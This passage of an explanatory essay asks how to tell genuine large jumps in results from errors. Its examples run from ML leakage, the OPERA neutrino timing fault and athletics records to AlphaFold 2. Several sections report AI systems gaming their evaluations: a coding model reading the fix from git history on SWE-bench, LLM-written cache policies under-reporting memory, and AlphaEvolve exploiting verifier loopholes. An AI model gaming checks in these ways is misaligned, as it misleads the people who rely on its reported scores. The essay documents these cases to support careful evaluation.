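Ken Schutte, a programmer, reran the code within about a week and described the fault in a blog post, *Bad numbers in the "gzip beats BERT" paper?* (2023). When the two closest texts belonged to different categories, the code counted the answer as correct if either category was right, which amounts to allowing two guesses. When Schutte allowed only one guess, accuracy on a set of news stories in Kirundi, a language of Burundi, fell from 90.5% to 85.8%, and gzip went from the best method in the comparison to the worst.

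Schutte also found that one dataset, of Filipino posts about dengue fever, had the same texts in its training and test sets. This leakage helped every method, but it helped gzip especially, because a test text's nearest neighbour was then an exact copy of itself. After the corrections, the gzip method still performed respectably for a very simple method that needs no training.

### Leakage in published research

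Leakage of the kind in the Filipino dataset is common in fields that use machine learning as a tool. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected studies that had found such errors in earlier work. The published version lists 294 affected papers in 17 fields, including medicine, software engineering and political science. By 2024 the list on their website had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

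They sort the errors into three groups. In the first, researchers fail to keep the training and test data apart. In the second, the model is given an input it shouldn't have, such as whether a patient takes blood pressure drugs when it is predicting who has high blood pressure. In the third, the test data don't represent the cases the researchers want to draw conclusions about.

The list of 648 papers includes only those in which somebody found a fault, so it doesn't give an error rate. Kapoor and Narayanan came closer to a rate by systematically examining one field, the prediction of civil wars in political science. Several papers had reported that complex models did this much better than logistic regression, a simple method that is decades old. Every paper they checked that made this claim contained leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better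 than logistic regression.

One of the errors shows how leakage can favour complex models over simple ones. Historical data on countries have many gaps, which researchers often fill with estimates. One study computed these estimates from the training and test data together, including whether a war had broken out, so the filled-in values carried traces of the answer. A flexible model can learn to recognise such traces, but a simple regression mostly can't. The faulty data therefore raised the complex model's score and left the baseline's almost unchanged, as a real advance would.

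### Exploits that gained only a little

In the first days of 2026, IQuest Lab, a Chinese developer, released a coding model, IQuest-Coder, and reported that it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix. Anthropic's much better-known Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2%. The test environments still contained each project's later history, including the fix itself, and IQuest-Coder sometimes looked it up with an ordinary command for viewing past changes. Users who read the recorded runs noticed this within days. Other researchers had reported the loophole the previous September, but IQuest had tested its model in older environments where it was still open.

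The corrected score was 76.2%. The difference of 5.2 points, or 26 bugs out of 500, was enough to change whether the model ranked above or below Claude Sonnet 4.5. As with the disputed Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries, nobody would have suspected a problem from the size of the claimed gain.

Dwivedula, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *VULCAN*, describe an exploit with an even smaller gain. They had a language model write rules for what to discard when a cache, a small, fast store for data that a program may soon need again, is full. The baseline was the simplest possible rule, which discards whatever has been in the cache longest. The model's rules stored extra information about each object in the cache, and a simulator counted the declared size of that information against the cache's capacity. Some rules declared 16 bytes per object but used up to 40, so they could hold more data than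 the cache had room for.

The first search tried 50 rules and improved results by 3% to 5.1%, partly through this exploit. According to the paper's appendix, all 50 rules under-reported their memory. According to the main text, several did, including the best one, and after the team fixed them by hand, the best rule beat the baseline by 1.2% to 13.66%. The two ranges probably measure different things, such as the spread across rules and across test workloads, so it's unclear how much of the original gain was spurious.

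The exploit could not have produced a very large gain. If each stored object takes up 4,096 bytes, hiding 24 bytes of notes per object makes room for only about 0.6% more objects. The gain would be larger with much smaller objects, but it would still have a limit, unlike the gain from stopping a clock.

Dwivedula and colleagues then repeated the search with Claude Code, an agent that can explore the simulator's code and test its own work. According to the appendix, the improvement rose to between 36.4% and 46.8%, and none of the rules under-reported their memory, the exploit that had inflated the earlier, smaller gain. The best rule did overwrite a value that it was only allowed to read, and the second-best contained a memory bug that the tests never triggered, but the paper does not suggest that either fault raised the score.

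Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) also encountered exploits when they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system used loopholes in the verifier instead of finding real solutions. A typical loophole arises when a condition must hold everywhere but the verifier checks it only at a limited number of points. For example, if a function must never be negative, the search may find one that dips below zero between those points.

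Tiny exploits matter in this kind of work because the real records are very close together. Suppose the task is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and the verifier tolerates overlaps of up to a millionth to allow for rounding. Each radius can then grow by half a millionth, which adds about 0.000013 to the sum. That is enough to take the record from someone whose circles don't overlap. Checking the solution with exact arithmetic prevents this exploit, which is too small to be caught by looking for implausibly large gains.

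### Which claims attract checkers

Most of these cases became known because the claims were striking and many people looked for faults. Outsiders exposed the faults in the AI CUDA Engineer, the MIT paper, the gzip paper and IQuest-Coder within days. The errors in the civil-war papers, which had a far smaller audience, stood for years. Few outsiders would have investigated a 5% improvement over the simplest possible baseline, and the small exploit in Vulcan is public only because the researchers inspected their own programs and reported what they found.

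Uneven scrutiny can make a constant rate of cheating seem to rise with rank on a leaderboard, and it can even reverse the true pattern in a list of exposed claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field produces 2,000 modest claims, of which 10% are spurious, and 20 huge ones, of which 5% are spurious. If outsiders check every huge claim but only one modest claim in 400, they will expose one huge claim and an average of 0.5 modest ones. Huge claims would outnumber modest ones on the list, even though they were half as likely to be spurious.

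Large gains that survive a check are also missing from such lists, because nobody writes a correction when a result holds up. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that an AI-driven search produced a program that spreads a language model's work across chips as evenly as a company's proprietary program and runs 13 times faster. If this gain is real, it should be counted when estimating what share of large claimed gains are errors or exploits, but a collection of failures would omit it.

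Corrections can disappear too. Sakana AI's page for the revised paper now shows only an abstract that doesn't mention the February results, and the official notice on the MIT paper refers to permissions, not errors. Kapoor and Narayanan's study of civil-war prediction avoids part of the selection problem because it covers a field instead of a single notorious paper. But they chose that field because people believed complex models had a large advantage there, so the size of the claims attracted scrutiny in this case too.

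## Case reports from physics, materials science and athletics

Results in physics, materials science and athletics are harder to check than published code, which anyone can rerun. A race can't be repeated, and few people have a particle accelerator. In these fields, a second instrument often exposes a false record. Most of the cases below are single claims, but one is a survey that counts errors across many papers on solar cells.

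### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In 2011 CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending a beam of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, to a laboratory 731 kilometres away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, a lead of about 18 metres.

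The team couldn't tell exactly when each neutrino departed, because each pulse of protons that produced them lasted 10,500 nanoseconds. Instead, they compared the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos with the shape of the pulses and found the time shift that gave the best match, with a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds. They estimated the combined systematic error, which shifts every measurement the same way, at 7.4 nanoseconds from twelve possible sources. The total error was about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large about twice in a billion attempts.

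A loose cable was the main reason OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The GPS signal that set OPERA's clock reached the underground detector through an optical fibre whose connector was not fully plugged in. Less light got through, the receiving circuit reacted late, and every neutrino's time stamp was too early. A later check using cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector showed an offset of about 73 nanoseconds. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly fast, partly cancelled the first. After correcting both, the team put the early arrival at 6.5 nanoseconds, with statistical and systematic errors of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

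The statistical error measured how much the result would vary if the team repeated the experiment with new neutrinos and the same equipment. Four times as many neutrinos would have halved that error, but the loose connector would still have shifted all their measured times equally. The systematic error should have covered the connector, and the team's list did include the fibre, with an uncertainty of 1.0 nanosecond. If that uncertainty had been 73 nanoseconds, the result would have been only 0.8 standard errors from zero.

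Repeating the measurement made the false result look stronger. In late 2011 CERN sent pulses 3 nanoseconds long, so that the team could match each neutrino to its own pulse. Twenty neutrinos gave an early arrival of 62.1 nanoseconds, with a statistical error of 3.7. This ruled out mistakes in the analysis of the long pulses, until then a reasonable suspicion, but the new measurement relied on the same clock and fibre. After the corrections, those 20 neutrinos gave −1.9 nanoseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) had reported a consistent result from a separate detector at Gran Sasso.

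Physicists had good reason to doubt the claim before anyone found the cable. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had travelled within two parts in a billion of the speed of light, and the difference OPERA reported was about 12,000 times larger than that limit. The supernova's neutrinos had far less energy, so the two results did not strictly contradict each other. But in the odds formula, the density of genuine results this large was close to zero, so even a very rare fault was a more likely explanation. Adam and colleagues seem to have understood this, since they declined to interpret the result theoretically and said they would keep looking for unknown systematic effects.

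### Hydrogen in carbon nanofibres

A tank of hydrogen for a car has to be heavy or highly pressurised, so a light solid that soaked up the gas would be very useful. In *Hydrogen Storage in Graphite Nanofibers* (1998), Chambers, Park and colleagues reported that one type of carbon fibre held enough hydrogen at room temperature for the gas to make up about 67% of the total weight. The US government's target for vehicles was then about 6.5%.

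That figure implies about two grams of hydrogen for every gram of carbon, or about 25 hydrogen atoms for each carbon atom. Methane, the hydrocarbon richest in hydrogen, has four. The claim could still be true, because hydrogen could in principle sit between the layers of carbon without bonding to them, but it would have to pack extraordinarily tightly.

Other laboratories could not reproduce anything like it. Tibbetts, Meisner and Olk of General Motors tested nine carbon materials, including fibres and nanotubes, and none stored as much as 0.1% of its weight in hydrogen at room temperature and about 35 times atmospheric pressure (*Hydrogen storage capacity of carbon nanotubes, filaments, and vapor-grown fibers*, 2001). The 1998 experiments used roughly three times that pressure, and the materials were not identical, but neither difference could plausibly explain a result several hundred times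 larger. Tibbetts and colleagues doubted every claim of storage above 1% at room temperature.

Experimenters often infer how much gas a sample has absorbed from the fall in pressure inside a sealed chamber. A small leak also lowers the pressure, and so does gas cooling after it enters the chamber. With a small sample, such a leak can look like an enormous uptake per gram, and repeating the test in the same chamber will give much the same result. This weakness of the method is well known, but it isn't an established explanation of the 1998 result, which the original researchers defended.

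### A third of solar cell papers

The nanofibre claim was hundreds of times too high. Errors in solar cell research are usually much smaller, but they are common enough for a survey to count. The efficiency of a solar cell is the share of the incoming light's power that it turns into electricity:

efficiency = (J × V × F) / P

Here *J* is the current per square centimetre when the cell's terminals are connected directly, *V* is the voltage when no current flows, *F* is the fill factor, a correction between 0 and 1, and *P* is the light power falling on each square centimetre.

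Researchers measure *J* under a lamp that imitates sunlight. If the lamp is too bright, or the cell gathers light from outside its stated area, *J* comes out too high. They can check for these errors by shining one colour at a time on the cell and recording what fraction of the light particles produce an electron. They multiply the fraction for each colour by the number of particles of that colour in sunlight, then add up the results to get a second value for *J*.

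Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current is 15 milliamps per square centimetre when measured under the lamp and 12.5 when measured colour by colour. With a voltage of 0.8 volts, a fill factor of 0.7 and the standard light power of 100 milliwatts per square centimetre, the efficiency is 8.4% from the lamp measurement and 7.0% from the other. A laboratory that reported only the first figure would overstate the efficiency by a fifth, which could easily be enough for a record.

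*Erroneous efficiency reports harm organic solar cell research* (Zimmermann et al., 2014) compared the two currents in published work on organic cells, which use carbon-based materials instead of silicon. The survey covered articles on high-performance organic and hybrid cells from a small selection of journals in 2011 and 2012. About a third of the articles may have overstated their cells' efficiency.

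The true share could be higher, because the comparison can't detect a mistake in the voltage or the fill factor, or one that affects both currents. It could also be lower, because a mismatch doesn't prove that the reported efficiency was wrong. The colour-by-colour method usually uses much weaker light, and some cells respond differently to weak light. A third is well below what the majority claim would require, and the survey can't test the rising-share claim because it has no error rate for ordinary cells to compare with the rate for high-performance ones.

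A follow-up, *Characterization of tandem organic solar cells* (2015), looked at cells that stack two or more light-absorbing layers, which are harder to measure. It concluded that 96% of the efficiencies published between January 2009 and September 2014 were not measured to the accepted standard. A measurement that departs from the standard can still be about right, so this doesn't show that 96% of the efficiencies were wrong.

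Researchers had already warned of the problem. innovations-report's *Leading Experts In Organic Solar Cells Say The Field Is Being Damaged* quotes Dennler and colleagues on an "endless and dangerous tendency to outbid the last report", with new world records appearing almost every month.

### The 10.49-second sprint

Sprint records in athletics also depend on an instrument, the wind gauge, because officials do not accept a record if the wind behind the runners averages more than 2.0 metres per second. On 16 July 1988, in a quarterfinal of the US Olympic trials in Indianapolis, Florence Griffith-Joyner ran 100 metres in 10.49 seconds with the wind gauge reading 0.0. Her time beat the previous record of 10.76 seconds by 2.5%.

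Several other readings suggest that there was in fact a strong wind:

- Earlier that day, Griffith-Joyner had run 10.60 in the first heat with a tailwind of 3.2 metres per second, and the gauge showed 3.9 in the second, according to Track and Field News' *U.S. Women's Olympic Trials* (1988).
- Canadian Running reports that the tailwind was at least 2.7 in every heat and quarterfinal except the first two quarterfinals, which both had readings of zero.
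- A gauge at the men's triple jump, which was going on at the same time, read 4.3, as SPORTbible notes.

The physicist Nicholas Linthorne compared many top 100-metre times with their wind readings and found a consistent relationship. According to *Flo Jo*, a 1994 magazine item, the only results that didn't fit were from the same two quarterfinals. The other runners' times are therefore evidence too. Diane Williams, who finished second to Griffith-Joyner, also ran a personal best.

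The matter is still disputed. Infobae (2022) mentions the theory that the wind was blowing across the track, in which case the gauge could have correctly read zero, because it measures only wind along the track. Canadian Running reports that a later study for the sport's governing body, which let the record stand, put the wind at 5.0 metres per second. Since 1997, the Association of Track and Field Statisticians has listed the time as "probably strongly wind-assisted, but recognised as a world ...".

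Even if the wind gauge was faulty, more than half of the improvement was real. Griffith-Joyner won the final the next day in 10.61 seconds with a legal wind. If officials had struck out the 10.49, she would still have beaten the old record by 0.15 seconds instead of 0.27. The claimed gain would have been smaller, but not spurious under the definition used here. Nobody else ran faster than 10.61 until Elaine Thompson-Herah ran 10.54 in 2021, which the Jamaica Observer calls the second-fastest time in history. Some people suspected Griffith-Joyner of doping, but she never failed a drug test.

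### How large a new record should be

Statisticians can estimate how far a new record is likely to beat the old one by studying the best performances of earlier years. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest of many observations, provides a standard formula. The chance that the best running time of a year is *x* or less is approximately

G(x) = 1 − exp{ −[1 − ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

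The number μ sets the typical best time, σ sets how much it varies, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, as it usually is for running, the fastest possible time under the model is μ + σ/ξ. Statisticians choose the three numbers that best fit the earlier results, often using the five or ten fastest runners of each year because one winner a year gives too little data. They can also let μ fall over time to allow for general progress.

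A new record is nothing unusual in itself, so what matters is its margin. The chance that a new record is as fast as *y*, given that somebody breaks the old record *r*, is

G(y) / G(r)

Robinson and Tawn (1995), in *Statistics for Exceptional Athletics Records*, applied extreme-value methods to the women's 3,000 metres. On 12 September 1993, the Chinese runner Wang Junxia took more than 10 seconds off the nine-year-old world record in a semifinal at China's National Games. She won the final the next day in 8 minutes 6.11 seconds, which was 16.51 seconds, or 3.3%, faster than the record before the semifinal.

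Robinson and Tawn used the five best times of each year from 1972 to 1992 to estimate the fastest time that the current population of runners could achieve. They concluded that Wang's record showed signs of being inconsistent with earlier performances, but the evidence was not strong. Smith's *Extreme Value Theory* (2009) gives the 90% confidence interval for the fastest achievable time as 0 to 501.1 seconds, which includes Wang's 486.11. Smith also tried a simpler model based on the years from 1980. Its 90% interval began at 488.2 seconds, just above Wang's time, but its 95% interval began at 481.9, below it.

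Smith then pointed out that the limit was the wrong thing to estimate, because a time can be possible and still be very unlikely as the next record. Suppose, with invented values, that the limit is 480 seconds and ξ is −0.2. The old record of 502.62 seconds is then 22.62 seconds above the limit, and Wang's time is 6.11 seconds above it. For rare events, the chance that a new record would be at least as fast as Wang's, G(y)/G(r), is close to (6.11/22.62)⁵, or about one in 700. The average new record would improve on the old one by less than four seconds.

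Nobody knows the true values of μ, σ and ξ, so Smith averaged the ratio over all values reasonably consistent with the earlier results. He estimated a 0.00047 chance that a new record in 1993 would be at least as fast as Wang's, and later revised the figure to 0.0006, or about one in 1,700.

The same calculation can give very different answers for an event that is changing quickly. In October 2024 the Kenyan runner Ruth Chepngetich won the Chicago Marathon in 2 hours 9 minutes 56 seconds, nearly two minutes faster than the women's world record. Mabe and Smith (2025), in *Is Ruth Chepngetich's Marathon World Record Valid?*, predicted the winning time from earlier races in Chicago. A model in which times had fallen at a steady rate since 1998 gave about a 1% chance of a winner under 2 hours 10 minutes. A model in which the fall sped up after 2016, just before a new kind of running shoe arrived,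 gave about a 25% chance and fitted the data better. Mabe and Smith concluded that they could not call the performance "too good to be true".

### Beamon's long jump

The largest of the famous improvements in athletics records is also the least suspicious. At the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, Bob Beamon jumped 8.90 metres when the record was 8.35, a gain of 6.6%. The distance of a jump grows roughly with the square of take-off speed, so this gain corresponds to about 3.2% more speed, close to Wang's margin. The jump was beyond the range of the officials' optical measuring device, so they measured it with a steel tape.

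Conditions helped Beamon. Mexico City is about 2,240 metres above sea level, where the air is roughly a fifth thinner, and the tailwind measured 2.0 metres per second, the most the rules allow. But the other finalists jumped in the same thin air, and the silver medallist, Klaus Beer, reached only 8.19 metres, so altitude can't explain most of Beamon's lead. The wind, however, may have varied from one jump to the next.

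Beamon never again jumped further than 8.22 metres. In a laboratory, a result that its author could not repeat would look like an error. Beamon's distance was real, but he never repeated the almost perfect run-up and take-off behind it. In 1991 Mike Powell jumped 8.95 metres in Tokyo, near sea level and with hardly any wind, which showed that a person could jump that far without Mexico City's advantages.

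### What improbability can't tell

A probability such as one in 1,700 assumes that the new result came from the same process as the old ones. If it is very small, either something rare happened or the process changed. The change could be a faulty gauge, a drug, a better training method or an exceptional athlete, and the calculation doesn't show which is most likely. That depends on how common each is and how often it produces a jump of that size, as in the odds formula. Smith drew a suitably narrow conclusion, calling Wang's time a very unusual outlier "whether drug-assisted or not".

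People also choose which records to test after noticing that they are strange. Athletics has dozens of events and a century of history, so occasional rare results are to be expected. If the sport has seen 1,000 world records, and each had a 0.0006 chance of being this extreme, the chance of at least one such record is about 45%.

The Herald reported that five women beat the old 3,000-metre record in the semifinals in Beijing, and Wang broke the 10,000-metre record by about 42 seconds that week. Five exceptional talents are unlikely to appear at the same meeting by chance, which suggests a cause the runners shared. That could have been their training, drugs or both. Wang tested negative both times she broke the 3,000-metre record. Smith and Weissman write in *Extreme Values* that direct evidence of illegal drug use became public only many years later.

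Chepngetich's case shows that an unremarkable probability doesn't prove that a record was clean either. Later in 2025, the Athletics Integrity Unit, which handles doping cases in the sport, banned her for three years over a sample from March of that year. The sample came five months after she set the record in Chicago, so it doesn't show that she was doping at the time, and the statistics could not have shown whether she was.

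*Records in stochastic processes* (2012) notes that records in long-distance running improved drastically after athletes began using erythropoietin, a hormone that raises the blood's capacity to carry oxygen. In the throwing events, almost no new records followed once laboratories could detect anabolic steroids in urine. These patterns across many records are much stronger evidence that drugs affect records than one astonishing time would be, although they don't identify which athletes doped.

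A statistical ranking also depends on the official measurements. *Determining the best track performances of all time* used extreme-value theory to compare runners across distances and decades, and ranked Griffith-Joyner's 10.49 first among women. The ranking left out wind-assisted times, but the 10.49 qualified because its official wind reading was zero (Lancaster University, 2016). If that reading was wrong, the model may have ranked a wind-assisted time first.

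### Faults outside the error bars

Error bars usually cover the variation that experimenters have observed and the faults they have thought of. OPERA's allowed one nanosecond for a fibre delay that was off by about 73. A solar cell laboratory can test a dozen cells under the same lamp and report how little they differ, but if the lamp is too bright, all twelve measurements will be wrong by about the same amount. The timer in Indianapolis was accurate to a hundredth of a second, but whether the time counted depended on a wind gauge that may have missed a wind of several metres per second. In each case, the reported precision did not account for the suspected fault, and the evidence of it came from a measurement that did not share it: another detector's clock, a second way of calculating the current, or the wind gauge at the triple jump.

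## Historical records of genuine large jumps, and the cost of dismissing them

An independent check can also confirm a result that looks too good to be true, and the odds formula depends on how often this happens. Most fields have too few verified records to estimate that rate, but researchers have searched the wider history of technology for genuine discontinuities.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

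AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, wanted to know whether AI was likely to advance suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in 21 areas, such as ship size, bridge spans and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. These areas have no common unit, so the researchers converted every jump into years of progress at the earlier rate:

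size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it was at least 10 years and large if it was at least 100. It also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation.

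| | Substantial | Large | Large and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trends with at least one such jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

There are fewer events than jumps because one event can affect several trends.

A jump equal to a century of progress at the previous rate can be a small percentage gain. A 10% improvement equals about a century of progress if the record has been rising by 0.1% a year, but only about three months if it has been doubling every two years. AI Impacts therefore measured how far each result departed from its trend, which is closer to what makes people suspicious than the percentage alone.

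### Three jumps of more than a century

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused large, robust jumps. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives from roughly half to twice that of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times, which AI Impacts equates to some 7,000 years of progress. They drew on nuclear fission, an energy source physicists had only recently discovered.

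Another of the ten concerns superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Since 1911, the highest such temperature had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. The next year, a related material, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, did so above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

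The reasoning that rightly discredited OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos would also have led physicists to reject this superconductivity result, since established theory seemed to forbid both. The theory about superconductors was much less secure than the light-speed limit, but that is easier to see now than in 1987. Further tests confirmed the superconductivity, and by 1988 similar materials were superconducting at about 125 kelvin.

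The third example is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, roughly four times as fast as the best ocean liner. AI Impacts puts this jump at 351 years of progress, though aircraft had been improving steadily. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed the fastest liners did not average until 1909. But no aeroplane could compete for the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles, so sixteen years of gains in speed appeared in the record all at once.

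The claim would have seemed incredible to someone who followed only the liners, but it could have been predicted from the range and speed of aircraft. Before calling a jump implausible, it is worth checking whether a rival technology has been catching up unnoticed.

### How common such jumps are

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends it studied, but it chose trends that looked likely to contain them. It therefore treats 32% as a loose upper bound on how often such jumps occur in similar trends.

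Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4, or 8%.

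Neither figure is very reliable. Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia entries and his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, which suggests his 8% may be too low. The two surveys also count different things. A technology such as aviation contains dozens of trends, and a jump in any one of them could put it on Sempere's list.

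The share of records that are jumps is more useful for judging a new record than the share of trends that contain one. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in AI Impacts' trends were large, robust jumps, or 14 in every thousand. If a field with the same rate also produces more than 14 false claims of that size for every thousand genuine records, most of its claimed jumps of a century or more will be false.

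That is a low threshold for the majority claim, and it would be lower still in an ordinary trend. But AI Impacts can't say whether any field meets it, because its data contain hardly any withdrawn records. The 1.4% also excludes real jumps from unclear trends. For example, a balloon reached 4,000 metres in 1784, 1,032 years ahead of schedule by the formula, but it is not among the ten.

### Jumps made by missing data

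Gaps in old records can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. AI Impacts looked at how many pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day with a cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds. Eli Whitney's 1793 gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, appeared to be more than a thousand years ahead, but the researchers suspect that they lack data on the machines in between.

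Suppose, for example, that a record stood at 100 in 1700 and rose by 1 unit a year until 1740, then by 20 units a year until 1750, when it reached 340. If the annual figures survive, the largest surprise is in the first fast year, when the record is 19 years ahead of the old trend. If the figures between 1700 and 1750 are lost, the 1750 record looks like a single jump to 190 years ahead of that trend.

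This resembles the unfair baselines in the audits of GPU programs. The 1750 machine is as good as recorded, but historians compare it with an old competitor because they have forgotten the more recent ones.

### Jumps made by the choice of measure

The same event can be a huge jump on one measure and no progress on another. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a message of 140 characters. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

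How large a jump looks also depends on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ship size had been growing exponentially, the ship was about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

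The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial failure. It never filled its holds, and its owners sold it after years of losses. It seems to fit a pattern in AI Impacts' data. AI Impacts classed 16 of its measures as "product features", which are desirable but are not the main purpose of the product, such as the size of a ship. These had 4.6 substantial jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other measures. A builder can push one feature very far by sacrificing others, much as an exploit raises a score at the expense of the task. The ship's size was real, but it would have been a spurious gain if size were used to measure how useful ships were.

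All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds independently, and one mistake spoils the result. With a success rate of *p* per step, the chance of completing the task is *p*²⁰:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects, is scored this way. Its score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for each of two other recent models.

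If every project had 20 independent parts, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would require the success rate per part to rise from about 83% to 96%. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows that a sixteenfold rise in the score can come from a much smaller change in underlying skill.

Dismissing the rise for that reason would be a mistake. A client usually can't use a video or a building plan with one broken part, so clients care about the number of finished projects, which did rise steeply. The score would mislead only someone who took it as a measure of the underlying skill. Someone who tracked the skill alone might wrongly expect the effect on freelance work to be as gradual as the improvement in skill.

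Even on a scale without a threshold, some stretches can be easier to cross than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI models complete half the time. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while another tenfold rise, to 5 hours, takes much more.

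Checking whether a jump appears on several measures is a partial safeguard. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four metrics over the period when developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress sped up on three of them. On the fourth, which uses a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not emphasised. The acceleration can therefore be real but limited to the kinds of work that developers trained for.

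### AlphaFold 2 and the structure nobody had solved

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for half a century biologists had tried to predict the shape from the chain. In the early 1990s some methods seemed to be improving quickly, but their developers may have been "predicting" structures they already knew. To prevent this, a group of scientists set up a contest called CASP in 1994. Every two years, the organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures are unsolved or unpublished. Assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results, without knowing which team made which prediction.

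The main score lays the predicted structure over the measured one and averages four percentages:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of the chain's central carbon atoms that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A largely random model scores around 20. A model scoring above 50 usually has the right overall fold, and one scoring above 90 is about as accurate as an experiment.

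In 2020 the DeepMind program AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that predictions for about two thirds of the 96 targets reached experimental accuracy, and that another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four. On difficult targets, the best models scored about 85, up from just over 60 in 2018.

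The results came in months before the conference, when the assessors knew DeepMind only as group 427. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall an online meeting in August 2020 at which one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". The assessors did suspect cheating, as some accounts say, but Grishin was naming the only two explanations he could think of, not accusing the group.

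Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, could test the predictions on a protein whose structure they had failed to solve for almost a decade, a receptor in the membrane of a single-celled organism. They had fired X-rays at crystals of the protein and recorded how brightly the rays scattered in each direction. Calculating a structure also requires the phase of each scattered wave, or where it is in its cycle, which detectors don't record. A sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply approximate phases, so they entered the receptor as a target. AlphaFold 2's model scored about 80, compared with about 55 for the next best, and was good enough for them to solve the structure readily.

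This was a much stronger test than another round of ordinary targets. The answer could not have leaked to the group, because no one had it. The test also did not depend on the GDT-TS formula, because a wrong model would not have fit X-ray data that the predictors had never seen.

AlphaFold 2 also exposed errors in the evaluator. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that, for one of the targets where the best predictions scored very badly, those predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better than the official structure did. A score can understate a real improvement when the candidate becomes more accurate than the evaluator.

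How surprising the jump was depends on where the earlier trend starts. For the hardest proteins, the best scores rose from about 20 in 1994 to about 40 in 2016, less than 1 point a year. At that rate, the 25 points gained between 2018 and 2020 came about 25 years early. But scores had risen by 20 points between 2016 and 2018, as teams adopted deep learning, and at that rate the 25 points came only half a year early. Even so, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had followed both contests closely, judged in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that DeepMind's 2018 result was within the usual expectations of academic progress and that the 2020 result was very different.

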